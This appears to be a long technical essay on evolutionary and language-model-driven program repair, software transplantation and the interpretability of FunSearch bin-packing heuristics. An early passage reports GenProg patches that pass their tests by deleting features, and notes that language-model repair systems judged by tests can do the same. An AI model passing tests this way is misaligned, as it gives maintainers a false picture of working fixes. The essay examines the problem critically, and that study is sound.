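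The retrospective's example is openldap, a directory server. GenProg stopped an attack by deleting a loop that handled large tags, the numbers that identify parts of a message. The repaired server can handle only 127 tags, but openldap defines about 30, so the limit has no practical effect. The retrospective also returns to the PHP patch that disabled single-character replacement. When the researchers replayed about 12,000 recorded requests to a room-booking website, the patch had no statistically detectable effect on the pages. If attackers are exploiting a serious vulnerability and nobody is available to repair it properly, stopping them may be worth losing a minor feature.

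These arguments are reasonable for particular patches, but they do not justify the 304 patches that failed the tests GenProg was supposed to apply, or the ones that produced wrong output on the new tests. A maintainer can accept the loss of a feature only if someone has noticed the loss. The openldap repair would need a warning in case a later version defines more tags.

Corrections to the published record were slow to appear. Martin Rinard, one of Qi's co-authors, wrote in a 2020 letter to Communications of the ACM that GenProg's developers had known about the faults since 2014 but that their websites still did not reflect them. Le Goues's research group, squaresLab, asks people on its project page to use a newer benchmark, ManyBugs, for future experiments, but in 2015 Qi and colleagues found some of the same problems in ManyBugs's PHP and libtiff tests.

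The developers took the wider lesson seriously. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) titled their conference talk looking back on a decade of program repair *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*.

### Genetic improvement of working software

Evolution can also edit software that has no bug, to make it faster, more accurate or more energy-efficient. This is called genetic improvement, and some of it grew directly out of GenProg. According to the retrospective by Le Goues and colleagues, about 30 percent of random changes to source code do no harm, so a search can try many variants that still work.

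Genetic improvement is easier to test than repair because the original program already gives acceptable answers. An engineer can run both versions on any number of new inputs and compare their outputs. Another advantage is that speed can improve gradually, so selection can favor small gains before it finds the best variant. Overfitting is still a danger, since a variant may be faster only because it omits work that the chosen inputs do not need.

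The best-known evolved change that a software project has accepted is Langdon's improvement to BarraCUDA, a program that uses graphics processors to match short pieces of DNA to a reference genome. Langdon worked with Brian Lam, one of BarraCUDA's developers, and the project adopted the improved version in 2015. In 2017 Langdon and Lam reported that it was up to three times faster on real data from the 1000 Genomes Project and more accurate on a small public benchmark. Part of the new code was handwritten, so evolution doesn't account for all of the improvement.

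The review therefore combined tests on real DNA data with the judgement of someone who already knew the program. DNA matching suits this kind of review because tests can measure both speed and match quality. A maintainer can check that the new version's matches are at least as good as the old one's without understanding why each edit saves time. As with Hillis's sorting network, engineers can reuse the code on the basis of test results, though no one can test it on every possible piece of DNA.

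Companies have also generally kept people in charge of accepting repairs. Facebook and Bloomberg have both used automatic repair systems, not all of them evolutionary, to suggest patches to their programmers. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun tested such suggestions in a controlled experiment with 40 developers. Developers were much more likely to fix a bug when they had a correct suggestion than when they had only tests. Suggestions that overfitted the tests made them less likely to fix it, though the harm was smaller than the benefit of a correct suggestion. A wrong patch can still point to the right part of the program, which Qi and colleagues also saw as the main use for Kali.

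### Language models as patch writers

Automated repair now relies largely on language models to propose patches. These models avoid two of GenProg's main restrictions because they can write statements that appear nowhere in the program and can change part of a formula. They can also use a written description of the bug, whereas GenProg's only information about it came from the tests. Software transplantation also supplies code the program lacks, by searching for it in other programs.

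There is less evidence on how this has affected the reliability of repairs. Le Goues and colleagues say that developers have become more willing to accept suggestions that need correction, but they base this on informal conversations with programmers in industry. They also report a perception that models may struggle with newly discovered security holes, which have few parallels in their training code. They give no measurements on either point and do not compare a language model with GenProg on the same bugs.

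Researchers still use evolution to produce code. In LLM-guided evolution, the method behind Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the variants. Repair systems built on language models commonly use tests to judge their patches, so they have the same problem that GenProg had with nullhttpd. If no test sends a valid POST request, a patch that disables POST requests will pass, whether random edits or a language model produced it.

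## Moving a routine from one program into another

GenProg can use only statements already in the faulty program. Software transplantation instead takes a routine, called the organ, from a donor program and adapts it to work in another, the host. μSCALPEL, a system from University College London, does this for C programs. *Automated Software Transplantation* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) presented it as the first system to move features automatically between unrelated programs.

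People wrote all the organs in these experiments. Evolution only selected which of an organ's statements to keep and connected them to the host. The results therefore show how well evolution can adapt human-written code to a new program, and conclusions about moving evolved code can only be inferred.

### From donor to host

A programmer first marks the function where the organ begins and the point in the host where a call to it should go. The programmer also supplies tests for the organ and for the host. μSCALPEL doesn't help with finding a useful feature or deciding where it belongs, both of which can be hard.

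Barr and colleagues illustrate the rest with `idct`, a function that computes a mathematical transform in an audio-streaming program. They move it into cflow, a tool that lists which functions in a C program call which others. They concede that nobody has much reason to do this, but it is a convenient example.

The first stage is static analysis, which examines the donor's code without running it. μSCALPEL follows the calls forward from `idct` to collect every function that `idct` might use, directly or indirectly. It also follows the calls backward to `main`, the function where the donor starts. The code on the shortest path between `main` and `idct` is called the vein, and it matters because it prepares the data that `idct` expects. Here the vein passes through three functions that send and receive audio packets.

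The organ and its vein contain far more code than the host needs, so the second stage uses genetic programming to cut them down. μSCALPEL copies the body of each function to the place that calls it and numbers all the statements. Each candidate has a list of statement numbers and a map that matches the organ's variables with the host's. The first candidates have only one statement each, because Barr and colleagues expected a good organ to need few of the donor's statements. Crossover can combine the statements of two parents and mix their maps. Mutation adds or replaces a statement, or changes one match in the map.

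A candidate that doesn't compile scores zero. Any other candidate scores

⅓ × (1 + share of tests that finish without a crash + share of tests passed)

so a perfect candidate scores 1. As with delta debugging, the tests determine what remains. One line in the vein wrote the decoded sound to a file. No organ test looked at that file, so evolution dropped the line.

In the third stage, μSCALPEL randomly picks one of the candidates that passed every test and inserts it into the host. It renames any variables whose names would clash with the host's. The researchers then run three sets of tests on the modified host: the tests its developers wrote, an extended set that exercises more of the host, and acceptance tests that check whether the new feature works.

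### Matching the variables

Suppose the organ calculates the average of a list of whole numbers. Its variables are `values`, the list, and `n`, the number of items. At the insertion point, the host has one list, `lines`, and three whole numbers. `eof` is 0 until the host reaches the end of a file, `cursor` is the current position in `lines`, and `length` is the number of items in `lines`.

μSCALPEL considers only host variables of the right type, so it has to match `values` with `lines`. It could match `n` with any of the three whole numbers. The table shows what the organ returns in three tests.

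| Match for `n` | Test 1: 2, 4, 6 | Test 2: 5, 5, 5, 5 | Test 3: 1, 3 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 4 | 5 | 2 | |
| `eof` (0, 0, 0) | crash | crash | crash | 0.33 |
| `cursor` (1, 2, 1) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| `length` (3, 4, 2) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.00 |

The organ divides by zero with `eof` and averages only the first one or two numbers with `cursor`. Using `cursor` still gives the right answer in the second test because all the numbers are the same. If that were the only test, `cursor` and `length` would both score 1, and μSCALPEL might implant either.

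The match for `idct` works the same way. A candidate that matches the length of its array with cflow's variable `curs` fails the tests, and a mutation can replace `curs` with `length`. Choosing among three variables wouldn't require evolution, but the number of possible maps grows quickly. If an organ has five whole-number variables and the host has 20, there are 20⁵ (3.2 million) possible maps, before μSCALPEL has chosen any statements.

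### Fifteen transplants

Barr and colleagues took one feature from each of five donor programs and tried to move it into each of three hosts. The donors ranged from 400 to 25,000 lines. The hosts were Pidgin, a chat program of 363,000 lines; SoX, an audio tool of 43,000 lines; and cflow, a 25,000-line program that was also a donor. They ran each of the 15 transplants 20 times because evolution gives different results each time.

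| Donor and feature | Pidgin | cflow | SoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio client: `idct` | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| MyTar: archiving files | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| cflow: analysing C code | 15 | 20 | 14 |
| TuxCrypt: encryption | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Web server: serving files | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number shows how many of the 20 runs passed every test in all three sets. Twelve of the 15 transplants succeeded at least 13 times, and the average run time for a transplant ranged from 3 to 89 minutes. The only transplant that succeeded in all 20 runs moved a feature of cflow back into cflow, where the surrounding code was the same as before. Overall, 188 of the 300 runs (63 percent) passed every test. That rate is good enough for an engineer who can run the program again, provided that the engineer can use the tests to tell good results from bad ones.

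The features in these experiments were fairly arbitrary, but in *Automated Transplantation of Call Graph and Layout Features into Kate*, Marginean, Barr and colleagues (2015) moved two that users of the text editor Kate had asked for. μSCALPEL's transplants passed all the tests in 34 of 40 runs, and the runs took an average of 101 minutes for one feature and 31 for the other.

### Failures and gaps in the tests

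All three complete failures involved the web server. This organ contains a loop that waits for requests and never ends, so a host that enters it never returns to its own code. In cflow and SoX, some of the developers' tests entered the loop and never finished. The web server's own acceptance tests still passed in 17 or 18 of the 20 runs on each host. A programmer would normally run such a loop alongside the rest of the program, but μSCALPEL can only trim the organ and connect its variables.

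In Pidgin, the same organ passed all of the developers' tests in all 20 runs. This result was uninformative because those tests ran only 8 percent of Pidgin's code and none of the organ's. When the researchers added tests that covered about half of the program, every run failed. The other four organs passed Pidgin's own tests in all 80 runs, but passed the extended set in only 67. A regression test can find damage only in the parts of the host that it runs. Pidgin is a chat program, so its developers had no reason to write tests for an archive tool or an encryption routine.

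Acceptance tests have the opposite weakness. They show whether the feature works but exercise little of the rest of the host, only 12 to 22 percent in SoX. They also left part of the organ untested in every transplant, and nearly half of it in one. One of the researchers adapted these tests by hand from the donor's, and some needed new code. Testing cflow inside Pidgin, for instance, required adding a window where the user could choose files.

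The tests compare the organ's output with the donor's, so they treat the donor as correct. This can be a problem, as with `idct`, which could receive an empty array in Pidgin and didn't handle it properly. The bug was already in the donor, but nothing there could trigger it. Barr and colleagues left the tests that exposed it out of their success rate because they were measuring whether the organ behaved as it had before. That makes sense as a measure of transplantation, but Pidgin's users still have the bug.

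### A video encoder for VLC

In a more practical case, Barr and colleagues moved H.264 encoding, a widely used video compression method, from the encoder x264 into the media player VLC. VLC already used x264 as a separate library, so they first built a version of VLC without it. μSCALPEL produced a working transplant in a single run that took 26 hours of computation.

They compared this with VLC's own history, in which 39 bursts of changes related to H.264 lasted 20 days on average. The comparison is rough, because the 20 days are calendar time and the developers may have worked on other things for most of it. The 26 hours also don't include the researchers' preparation, which involved switching off x264's assembly code and working around parts of the C code that μSCALPEL couldn't parse.

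The modified VLC passed all its tests, but it was not as good as the original. It encoded video up to eight times more slowly, because the organ lacked the assembly code. It also produced files up to 1.7 times as large, because μSCALPEL extracted x264's lossless mode, the only one the researchers' tests covered, whereas VLC normally discards some detail to save space. Evolution also removed one x264 function's check that it had received the memory it requested, because the request never failed in the tests. Even the extended tests ran only 49 percent of the organ's code.

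In an entry for the Humies, annual prizes for results of evolutionary computation, Barr and colleagues reported that the transplanted encoder was 2.4 percent faster than x264 on eight video clips. They presumably ran x264 without its assembly code too. They describe the speedup as a side effect of the genetic programming. If some of the speedup came from removing checks, an engineer might prefer the slower version.

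The transplant also made well-written code harder to read. The organ has about 23,000 lines, roughly half of them declarations of global variables. μSCALPEL copied functions into the places that called them, replaced their return statements with jumps, and generated names such as `$_x264_encoder_open_142_h1`. It also left at least one empty `if` statement. A maintainer can still consult the original x264 source, where the same code has sensible names and a clear structure.

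### Several donors and several organs

A host can receive code from more than one donor. Barr and colleagues mention earlier work by Justyna Petke, who helped develop μSCALPEL, in which she and others combined fragments from several versions of the same program to make it faster. Versions of one program share most of their variables and functions, so they need much less matching than a web server and a chat program do.

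Transplanting several organs into one host can also duplicate code. If a text editor's spell checker and plug-in manager use the same small database, transplanting them one after the other could insert the database twice. Souza, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Software Product Line Engineering via Software Transplantation*, extended μSCALPEL to deal with this. Their approach, FOUNDRY, is meant for software product lines, which are families of related programs that share a common base and differ in their features. Its tool, prodScalpel, checks whether the host already has each function before inserting it. The tool can extract organs that span many files, and it stores them untrimmed so that engineers can adapt the same organ to different hosts.

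In one case study, prodScalpel moved three features, one each from cflow and the text editors kilo and VI, into a stripped-down version of VI. This took about 28 hours of computation and nearly six hours of a person's time. prodScalpel could not extract two much larger features from the editor VIM, a spell checker with about 104,000 lines and a search function with about 153,000. The tool that traced VIM's calls had trouble with function pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a function to call, so prodScalpel copied code that the features didn't need and missed code that they did.

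Souza and colleagues also compared prodScalpel with 20 people who had experience with product lines. Ten restored a 239-line feature that the researchers had removed from neatvi, a small text editor. The other ten moved a 170-line feature from the archive tool MyTar into neatvi. Everyone had four hours and the same information as prodScalpel, including the entry point, the insertion point and the tests.

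| Task | People who succeeded | Their average time | prodScalpel runs that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a feature to neatvi | 9 of 10 | 84 minutes | 20 of 20 | 20 minutes |
| Move a feature from MyTar | 3 of 10 | 143 minutes | 19 of 20 | 27 minutes |

People had much more trouble with the second task, although its feature was smaller, and said afterwards that adapting a feature to a different codebase was hard. Automation should help most with this kind of work. But the researchers had chosen small programs to avoid tiring the participants, who did not know the code in advance. To count as a success, a result only had to pass the tests, which covered just under three quarters of the program. The experiment does not show whether the human or the automatic versions would be easier to maintain.

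Maintenance is a concern for any transplant because the host has its own copy of the organ, which doesn't get the fix if the donor's developers later correct a bug in the original. In an award entry for the 2025 journal version, Souza and colleagues suggest periodically transplanting the feature again from the updated donor. Engineers could also copy only the fix into the host.

### Transplanting a patch

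*Automated Patch Transplantation*, by Shariffdeen, Tan and colleagues, describes PatchWeave, a tool that moves fixes between programs that do similar jobs. Programs that read the same file format often have the same security hole, and once one project publishes its fix, attackers know what to look for in the others. PatchWeave needs the donor program before and after the fix, the vulnerable host program, and a file that triggers the bug in both programs.

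One such bug affected JasPer and OpenJPEG, two programs that read JPEG 2000 images. Both multiply the number of tiles across an image by the number down it to work out how much memory they need. A malicious file could make the product too large for the variable that stored it. JasPer's developers fixed this by checking the multiplication first. JasPer calls the two numbers `numhtiles` and `numvtiles`, while OpenJPEG calls them `tw` and `th`, so the check would not work in OpenJPEG without changes.

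To find the matching variables, PatchWeave runs both programs on the malicious file and records how each variable depends on its bytes. It matches two variables only if they have the same value and the programs calculated them from the file in equivalent ways. If several variables qualify, it chooses the one with the most similar name. In the average example, this would rule out a `cursor` that equalled `length` by coincidence, unless the host had calculated both in the same way. PatchWeave also finds the insertion point itself and copies any helper function the fix needs, as it did with JasPer's function for checking multiplications.

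PatchWeave succeeded in 20 of 24 tasks. All six transplants between versions of the same program worked, as did 14 of the 18 between different programs. In two of the four failures, the donor's patch also contained unrelated changes, and PatchWeave could not separate or translate the relevant part. In the other two, the malicious file made the program repeat its loops so many times that the analysis became impractical. The researchers also tried modified versions of the malicious files on the hosts and found no new crashes or unwanted differences in output in any of the 20 successful cases.

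CodeCarbonCopy uses a similar comparison to move whole features. According to MIT CSAIL's *Automatic code reuse*, it feeds the same file to the donor and host programs and compares how they process it. Seven of its eight transplants between image-processing programs worked. Its developers included Martin Rinard and Fan Long, who also worked on the reanalysis of GenProg's patches. Matching variables by what they mean is safer than matching them by type and relying on the tests, but it requires two programs that can read the same input, so it would not help move an encryption routine into a chat program.

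### If the organ had evolved

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers moved a routine that evolved in one program into an unrelated one. The closest is probably Babel Pidgin, an earlier project at University College London that added automatic translation to Pidgin. Langdon (2015) calls it the first automated transplant of one piece of software into a larger one. But the researchers evolved the translation feature themselves and grafted it into Pidgin, rather than extracting it from another program. The project is therefore a good precedent for putting evolved code into a large host, but it offers little evidence about extracting such code from a system in which it has become entangled with everything else.

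That first step would often be the hardest. μSCALPEL needs a function as the organ's entry point, and evolved code may have no functions. In the Avida organism that Lenski and colleagues analyzed, most of the instructions behind EQU also served other functions. It has no entry point to mark, and an extraction that followed every dependency would collect most of the organism. Tierra's template matching would hinder static analysis, as VIM's function pointers did in prodScalpel. If the donor were a parasite, the missing code would be in its host.

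μSCALPEL can collect the vein, the code that prepares an organ's surroundings, only if such code exists. The four-byte Z80 copier relies on certain registers being zero, but none of its instructions sets them to zero, so an extractor would not detect that anything was missing. Matching the variables would also be harder, because a register in evolved code may hold several unrelated values in turn. A language model moving code between ordinary programs could use names and comments as clues to what each variable means, but evolved machine code has neither.

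Even a clean extraction would leave the engineer without a contract, a statement of which inputs the routine accepts and what it guarantees in return. Programmers often omit contracts too, but `idct` implements a known mathematical transform, so anyone can work out what it should do with an array and decide that its failure on an empty one is a bug. With an evolved routine, the only reference may be the donor's own behaviour. A transplant of tree C that crashed at x = 0, as the original does, would pass a comparison with the donor.

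Trimming adds a further risk. The original fitness function shaped the organ's behaviour, but the organ tests determine which parts μSCALPEL keeps. If those tests are narrower than the fitness function, μSCALPEL may delete something that the first search took thousands of generations to find, much as it extracted only x264's lossless mode. A reviewer may recognise a deleted memory check in human code and put it back, but could mistake the equivalent line in evolved code for an intron.

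An engineer can reduce these risks by choosing code whose boundaries people set before evolution began. In *Experiments in Genetic Divergence for Emergent Systems*, McGowan, Wild and Porter (2018) evolved new versions of the building blocks in software that assembles itself while running, and some suited particular operating conditions better than any existing version. Such a building block already has a defined place in the system, so the engineer doesn't have to cut it out of a larger program.

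Hillis's sorting networks are even easier to move, because they depend on nothing else in the program and an engineer could simply copy the list of exchanges. For a routine with clear inputs but incomplete tests, leaving the code untrimmed and putting a wrapper around it would be safer. The wrapper could set every register or variable the routine expects and reject inputs outside the tested range. The host program would contain some dead code, but the engineer would not have to decide which parts of an unexplained program were safe to delete.

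## Bin-packing rules evolved with a language model

When a language model writes the variants in an evolutionary search, the code has the names and layout that evolved machine code lacks, so it should be easier to explain. Google DeepMind's FunSearch is a good test. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) reported that its programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025, revised June 2026) tried to explain the rules that FunSearch had evolved for packing items into bins. They used a stricter definition from Kim and colleagues, which requires that a user be able to predict a method's results.

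### One function inside a fixed program

FunSearch evolves only one Python function inside a working program, called the skeleton. A person writes the skeleton and a fitness function. In the bin-packing skeleton, the program takes the next item, lists the bins with enough room and passes them to the function, which returns a score for each bin. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. Fitness is the negative of the number of bins used.

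Each round of the search has four steps:

1. FunSearch picks two functions from the population. It favours high scores and, among functions with identical results, short ones.
2. It puts both into a prompt, the worse one first, labels them as versions 0 and 1, and adds the opening line of version 2.
3. The language model writes the rest of version 2.
4. The computer runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards the function if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result, and otherwise adds it to the population with its score.

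The model can combine the two functions in the prompt or add something new, so it performs both crossover and mutation. The population consists of ten islands that evolve separately. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the five worst islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island. An experiment takes about a million calls to the model. The researchers used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and did not train it further on their problems.

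The researchers also tried replacing the language model with the kind of random changes traditionally used in genetic programming. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, this did much worse on a problem in combinatorics, even after more than 50 million programs, though better than the researchers had expected. They also had to keep adding operations to the list of possible changes by hand, whereas the language model could already write ordinary Python.

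The model's contribution is nevertheless narrow. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a critical review of FunSearch, objects that nobody tells the model what problem it is working on. This is slightly overstated, because the description inside each function mentions adding an item to a bin. But the model's task is only to write another function like the two it is shown, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues agree that it probably makes little use of the context. A sensible variable name in the output may therefore reflect the habits of human programmers more than any plan for packing bins.

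### Packing items as they arrive

Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time, and the program must place each one before it receives the size of the next. It cannot move an item later.

BestFit, a standard rule, puts each item into the bin with the least free space that can still hold it. FirstFit uses the first bin in the list with enough room, and WorstFit uses the bin with the most free space among those already in use. None of these rules relies on assumptions about the sizes of later items. FunSearch started from a one-line Python version of BestFit, which scores each bin by the negative of the space that would remain after adding the item.

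Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved rules for two distributions of item sizes. In the first, sizes are whole numbers chosen uniformly from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. In the second, sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling workloads. Most of these sizes are fairly close to 40, and each bin holds 100. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound on the fewest possible.

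| Test items | FirstFit | BestFit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, lists of 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform, lists of 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, lists of 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, one list of 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

Herrmann and Pallez call the best evolved rule for uniform items c12 and the best one for Weibull items c14.

### Working through c12

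The whole of c12 is a list of eleven cases. It calculates how much space the item would leave in a bin and looks up a score:

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 18 | 0.98 |
| 19 or 20 | 0.98 |
| 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 55 units free, another has 70, and the next bin is empty, with all 150 free.

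| Free space | Space left | BestFit's score | c12's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 15 | −15 | 0.97 |
| 70 | 30 | −30 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 110 | −110 | 0.99 |

BestFit puts the item in the bin with 55 free, leaving 15 units that no later item can use because the smallest possible item is 20. Under c12 the other two bins tie, and the skeleton breaks ties by choosing the first one in the list. Bins in use come before empty ones, so the item goes into the bin with 70 free and leaves 30.

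If the next two items are 55 and 30, c12 fills both bins exactly, while BestFit has to open a third. But if the next item is 70, BestFit fills a bin exactly and c12 has to open a new one. Keeping useful gaps saves bins only if enough items arrive that fit them. Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 used 2.0 percent fewer bins than BestFit on average for lists of 500 items, but that BestFit did better for lists of fewer than 90.

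Several of c12's cases never affect which bin it chooses. An empty bin is always available, and since no item is larger than 100, it would have at least 50 units left and score 0.99. c12 never chooses a bin with a lower score, so it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units, whether such a bin scores 0.9 or 0.98. Herrmann and Pallez point out that an engineer can delete ten lines of the function, the five cases from "8 or 9" to "19 or 20".

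The engineer has to keep the case for 21, although it looks just as useless. Its condition is "21 or less", so once the other five cases are deleted, it applies to every bin that would have 8 to 21 units left and gives it a score of 0.98. Without that case, these bins would score 0.99, the same as the empty bin, and would be chosen whenever they came first.

The ten lines are semantic introns. They run and return a number, but the number never affects which bin is chosen. The lines remained in the published version even though the FunSearch team removed unused lines, renamed some variables and added comments before publication. Readers of the paper therefore saw clearer code than the search had produced.

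Without the introns, the rule can be stated in words: if the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, choose the tightest fit, and otherwise use the first bin where it would leave at least 22. Herrmann and Pallez tested almost exactly this version. It differs slightly from c12, which scores gaps of 4 and 5 equally, but it used the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8 percent of the test lists and never differed by more than one. By the standard of this test, c12 is interpretable, because a reader can predict its choices from the code and see why they save space.

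### The neighbouring bin in c14

The rule for Weibull items is only four lines of arithmetic. Let s be the size of the item, b the free space in a bin and c the largest free space in the list, which equals the capacity as long as the list includes an empty bin. The function works in three steps:

1. Give each bin the score (b − c)² ÷ s + b² ÷ s² + b² ÷ s³.
2. If the bin has more room than the item needs, put a minus sign in front of its score.
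3. From every score except the first, subtract the score of the previous bin in the list.

The value of the formula in step 1 falls as b rises over nearly the whole range, though the formula looks complicated. After step 2, only a bin that the item fills exactly has a positive score, and among the others the emptiest bin has the highest score. If the function ended there, it would use a perfect fit when there was one and otherwise open a new bin, which is a terrible way to pack. Everything else it does depends on step 3, and the code contains no explanation of that step.

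To see why this step is strange, suppose an item of size 40 must be packed when two bins in use have 50 and 70 units free and the next bin is empty.

| Free space, in list order | Scores after step 2 | Scores after step 3 | Bin chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 70, 100 | −64.1, −25.6, −6.4 | −64.1, 38.5, 19.2 | The one with 70 free |
| 70, 50, 100 | −25.6, −64.1, −6.4 | −25.6, −38.5, 57.7 | The empty one |

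Both rows contain the same bins, but c14 selects a different one because a different bin comes first. A fairly full bin raises the score of the bin after it. If an engineer moved c14 into a program that sorts its bins by free space, the function's decisions would change even though its code had not. They would also change in a program that lists an empty bin only when nothing else fits, because c would then no longer equal the capacity.

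Herrmann and Pallez write that they could interpret the rule from its code only as far as step 3 and had to experiment after that. They noticed that after this step a bin scores well if it is nearly empty or follows a fairly full one, which suggested a comparison with WorstFit. They ran c14 on 50,000 items and recorded what WorstFit would have done with each one in the same situation. When both rules used a bin that already contained items, they mostly chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used an existing one.

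For those disagreements, Herrmann and Pallez next measured how much space the item would have left in WorstFit's bin. In most cases it was less than about 20 units. In their resulting working description, c14 uses a perfect fit if there is one, otherwise uses WorstFit if the item would leave more than about 20 units, and otherwise opens a new bin. The function contains neither the number 20 nor a simple expression that gives it.

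This description is only approximate. In the second row of the table, WorstFit would put the item in the bin with 70 units free, leaving 30, so by this description c14 should use that bin too, but it opens a new one. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that the differences are not negligible. They also say that they report only their successful experiments, which came after several failed attempts. Although the four lines of c14 are easy to follow, two specialists needed a series of experiments to describe roughly what the code does.

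### The EoH rule and its comment

*Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) introduced EoH, a system in which a language model evolves a plain-language description of each rule together with its code. It needs only a few thousand requests to the model. EoH's best rule for the same Weibull items depends only on s and b, so the order of the bins matters only for ties. Herrmann and Pallez still found the rule hard to explain.

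One part of the score is very large when the item would leave 0 or 1 units of space and falls quickly to almost nothing when it would leave more. Another part simplifies to (s ÷ b) × √(b − s), where s is the item's size and b is the bin's free space before the item is added. This part is greatest when the space left equals the item's size. For an item of 40 and a capacity of 100, the rule accepts a bin that would have 0 or 1 units left, or at least 27, and otherwise opens a new one. c12 and c14 follow the same pattern, but here a reader can calculate the upper threshold from the formula. For items of 25 or more, the threshold is about s² ÷ (100 − s), so it rises with the item's size.

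The comments are less helpful. One describes a term as an adjustment "to penalize large bins", but the code adds 0.8 to the score of any bin whose free space is more than four times the item's size and 0.3 to the scores of the others. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, so the term favours large bins.

### A replacement with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that the evolved rules all rely on one principle, and they wrote it as a rule with two adjustable thresholds, a and b (b here is no longer the free space in a bin):

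1. If the item would leave no more than about a units in some bin, choose the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, choose a bin where it would leave at least about b units, using FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit to decide between them.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

They tried many combinations of thresholds and compared the best with the evolved rules.

| Items | Rule for step 2 | a | b | Average improvement on the evolved rules | Average improvement on BestFit |
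|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | FirstFit | 5 | 24 | 0.71% over c12 | 2.71% |
| Weibull | WorstFit | 1 | 21 | 0.12% over c14, 0.15% over EoH | 3.39% |

These margins over the evolved rules are small. The 0.71 percent margin is one or two bins on a list of 500 uniform items, which needs about 200 bins. The 0.12 percent margin is two or three bins on a list of 5,000 Weibull items, which needs about 2,000. Herrmann and Pallez also appear to have chosen the best thresholds from the same runs whose results they report, which would make their rule look slightly better than it is. Their point holds even without better packing, because their rule packs about as well as the evolved ones and is simple enough to explain in a few sentences.

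An engineer can also use the explanation to adapt the rule. A gap smaller than nearly every item is wasted, so b should be close to the size that few items fall below. No uniform item is smaller than 20. The Weibull items have no such firm limit, but only about 8 percent of them are smaller than 20. Several nearby pairs of thresholds worked about equally well, and the search for good ones took a few minutes on a laptop. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that a FunSearch experiment with two million programs costs $800 to $1,400.

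The explanation also makes the rule's weakness easy to see. If every item is smaller than b, the rule stops filling each bin when about b units remain, so it can use up to c ÷ (c − b) times as many bins as necessary, where c is the capacity of a bin. With c at 100 and b at 21, it can use up to about 27 percent more bins than necessary.

### Performance on other items

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested how well such rules pack items that the rules had not been evolved for. They ran five rules from FunSearch and EoH and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. BestFit came first overall, averaging 5.85 percent more bins than a simple lower bound. c14 came last on every dataset, including one with items from a different Weibull distribution, and averaged 113 percent more bins than the lower bound.

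c14 did work on new lists of the kind it had evolved for, where it again beat BestFit, with 0.69 percent excess bins against 4.14 percent for 5,000 items. Its advantage was much smaller for 1,000 items, at 3.66 against 4.63 percent, which fits the explanation that gaps are worth keeping only if many items are still to come.

c12 came second overall and was close to BestFit on most datasets, and its code suggests a reason. Its limits are fixed at 7 and 21 units, but many of the datasets have bins with a capacity of 1,000 or more. In bins that large, an item seldom leaves a gap of less than 22 units, so c12 should behave much like FirstFit. It may have done well on unfamiliar items mainly because the part that FunSearch had evolved had so little effect there. Someone choosing a rule for large bins could have worked this out in advance from c12's eleven cases, but the formula in c14 gives no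 comparable warning.

Sim and colleagues also used a standard tuning tool to look for better constants for the evolved rules. Averaged over all the datasets, the new constants improved c14 by 0.88 percent and worsened c12 by 2.5 percent. The researchers suggest that the rules are so specialised that no tuning would help. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because they tuned each rule on items like those it had evolved for, not on the new items.

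Herrmann and Pallez retuned their thresholds for each new distribution. The best version of their rule then beat BestFit and every evolved rule in a deliberately limited set of tests, all with uniform or Weibull items. They acknowledge that with fixed thresholds the rule would be as specialised as c12. Its advantage is that an engineer knows which two thresholds to change and what each one does.

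### How much the evolved code helped

Herrmann and Pallez go further and argue that these rules contributed no scientifically interesting idea, meaning one that explains why a method works and can guide the design of others. They compare their analysis of c14 to the study of a black box, a program whose code nobody can see. That analogy is a little too strong, because they chose to compare c14 with WorstFit after reading step 3. Reading the code gave them the idea, although they needed experiments to turn it into a description.

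The FunSearch team had already published the central idea behind Herrmann and Pallez's replacement. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that several of their evolved rules put an item in the fullest suitable bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise tend to leave more space. They explained that this helps avoid gaps of 18 or 19 units, which BestFit may leave and no item can ever fill. Herrmann and Pallez checked this observation, made it precise and showed that this behaviour accounts for most of the rules' performance. Their replacement is therefore partly a product of FunSearch. It is also an example of the workflow that Romera-Paredes and colleagues had proposed, in which researchers study an evolved program, pick out useful features and use them to find something better.

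Herrmann and Pallez concede that their study seems to support this workflow, and that knowing in advance that some rule could beat BestFit may have helped them. Researchers normally don't know whether a better solution exists, and knowing that one does can justify a long search. A fairer test would give specialists the distribution of item sizes but no evolved rules, and see whether they found the two thresholds.

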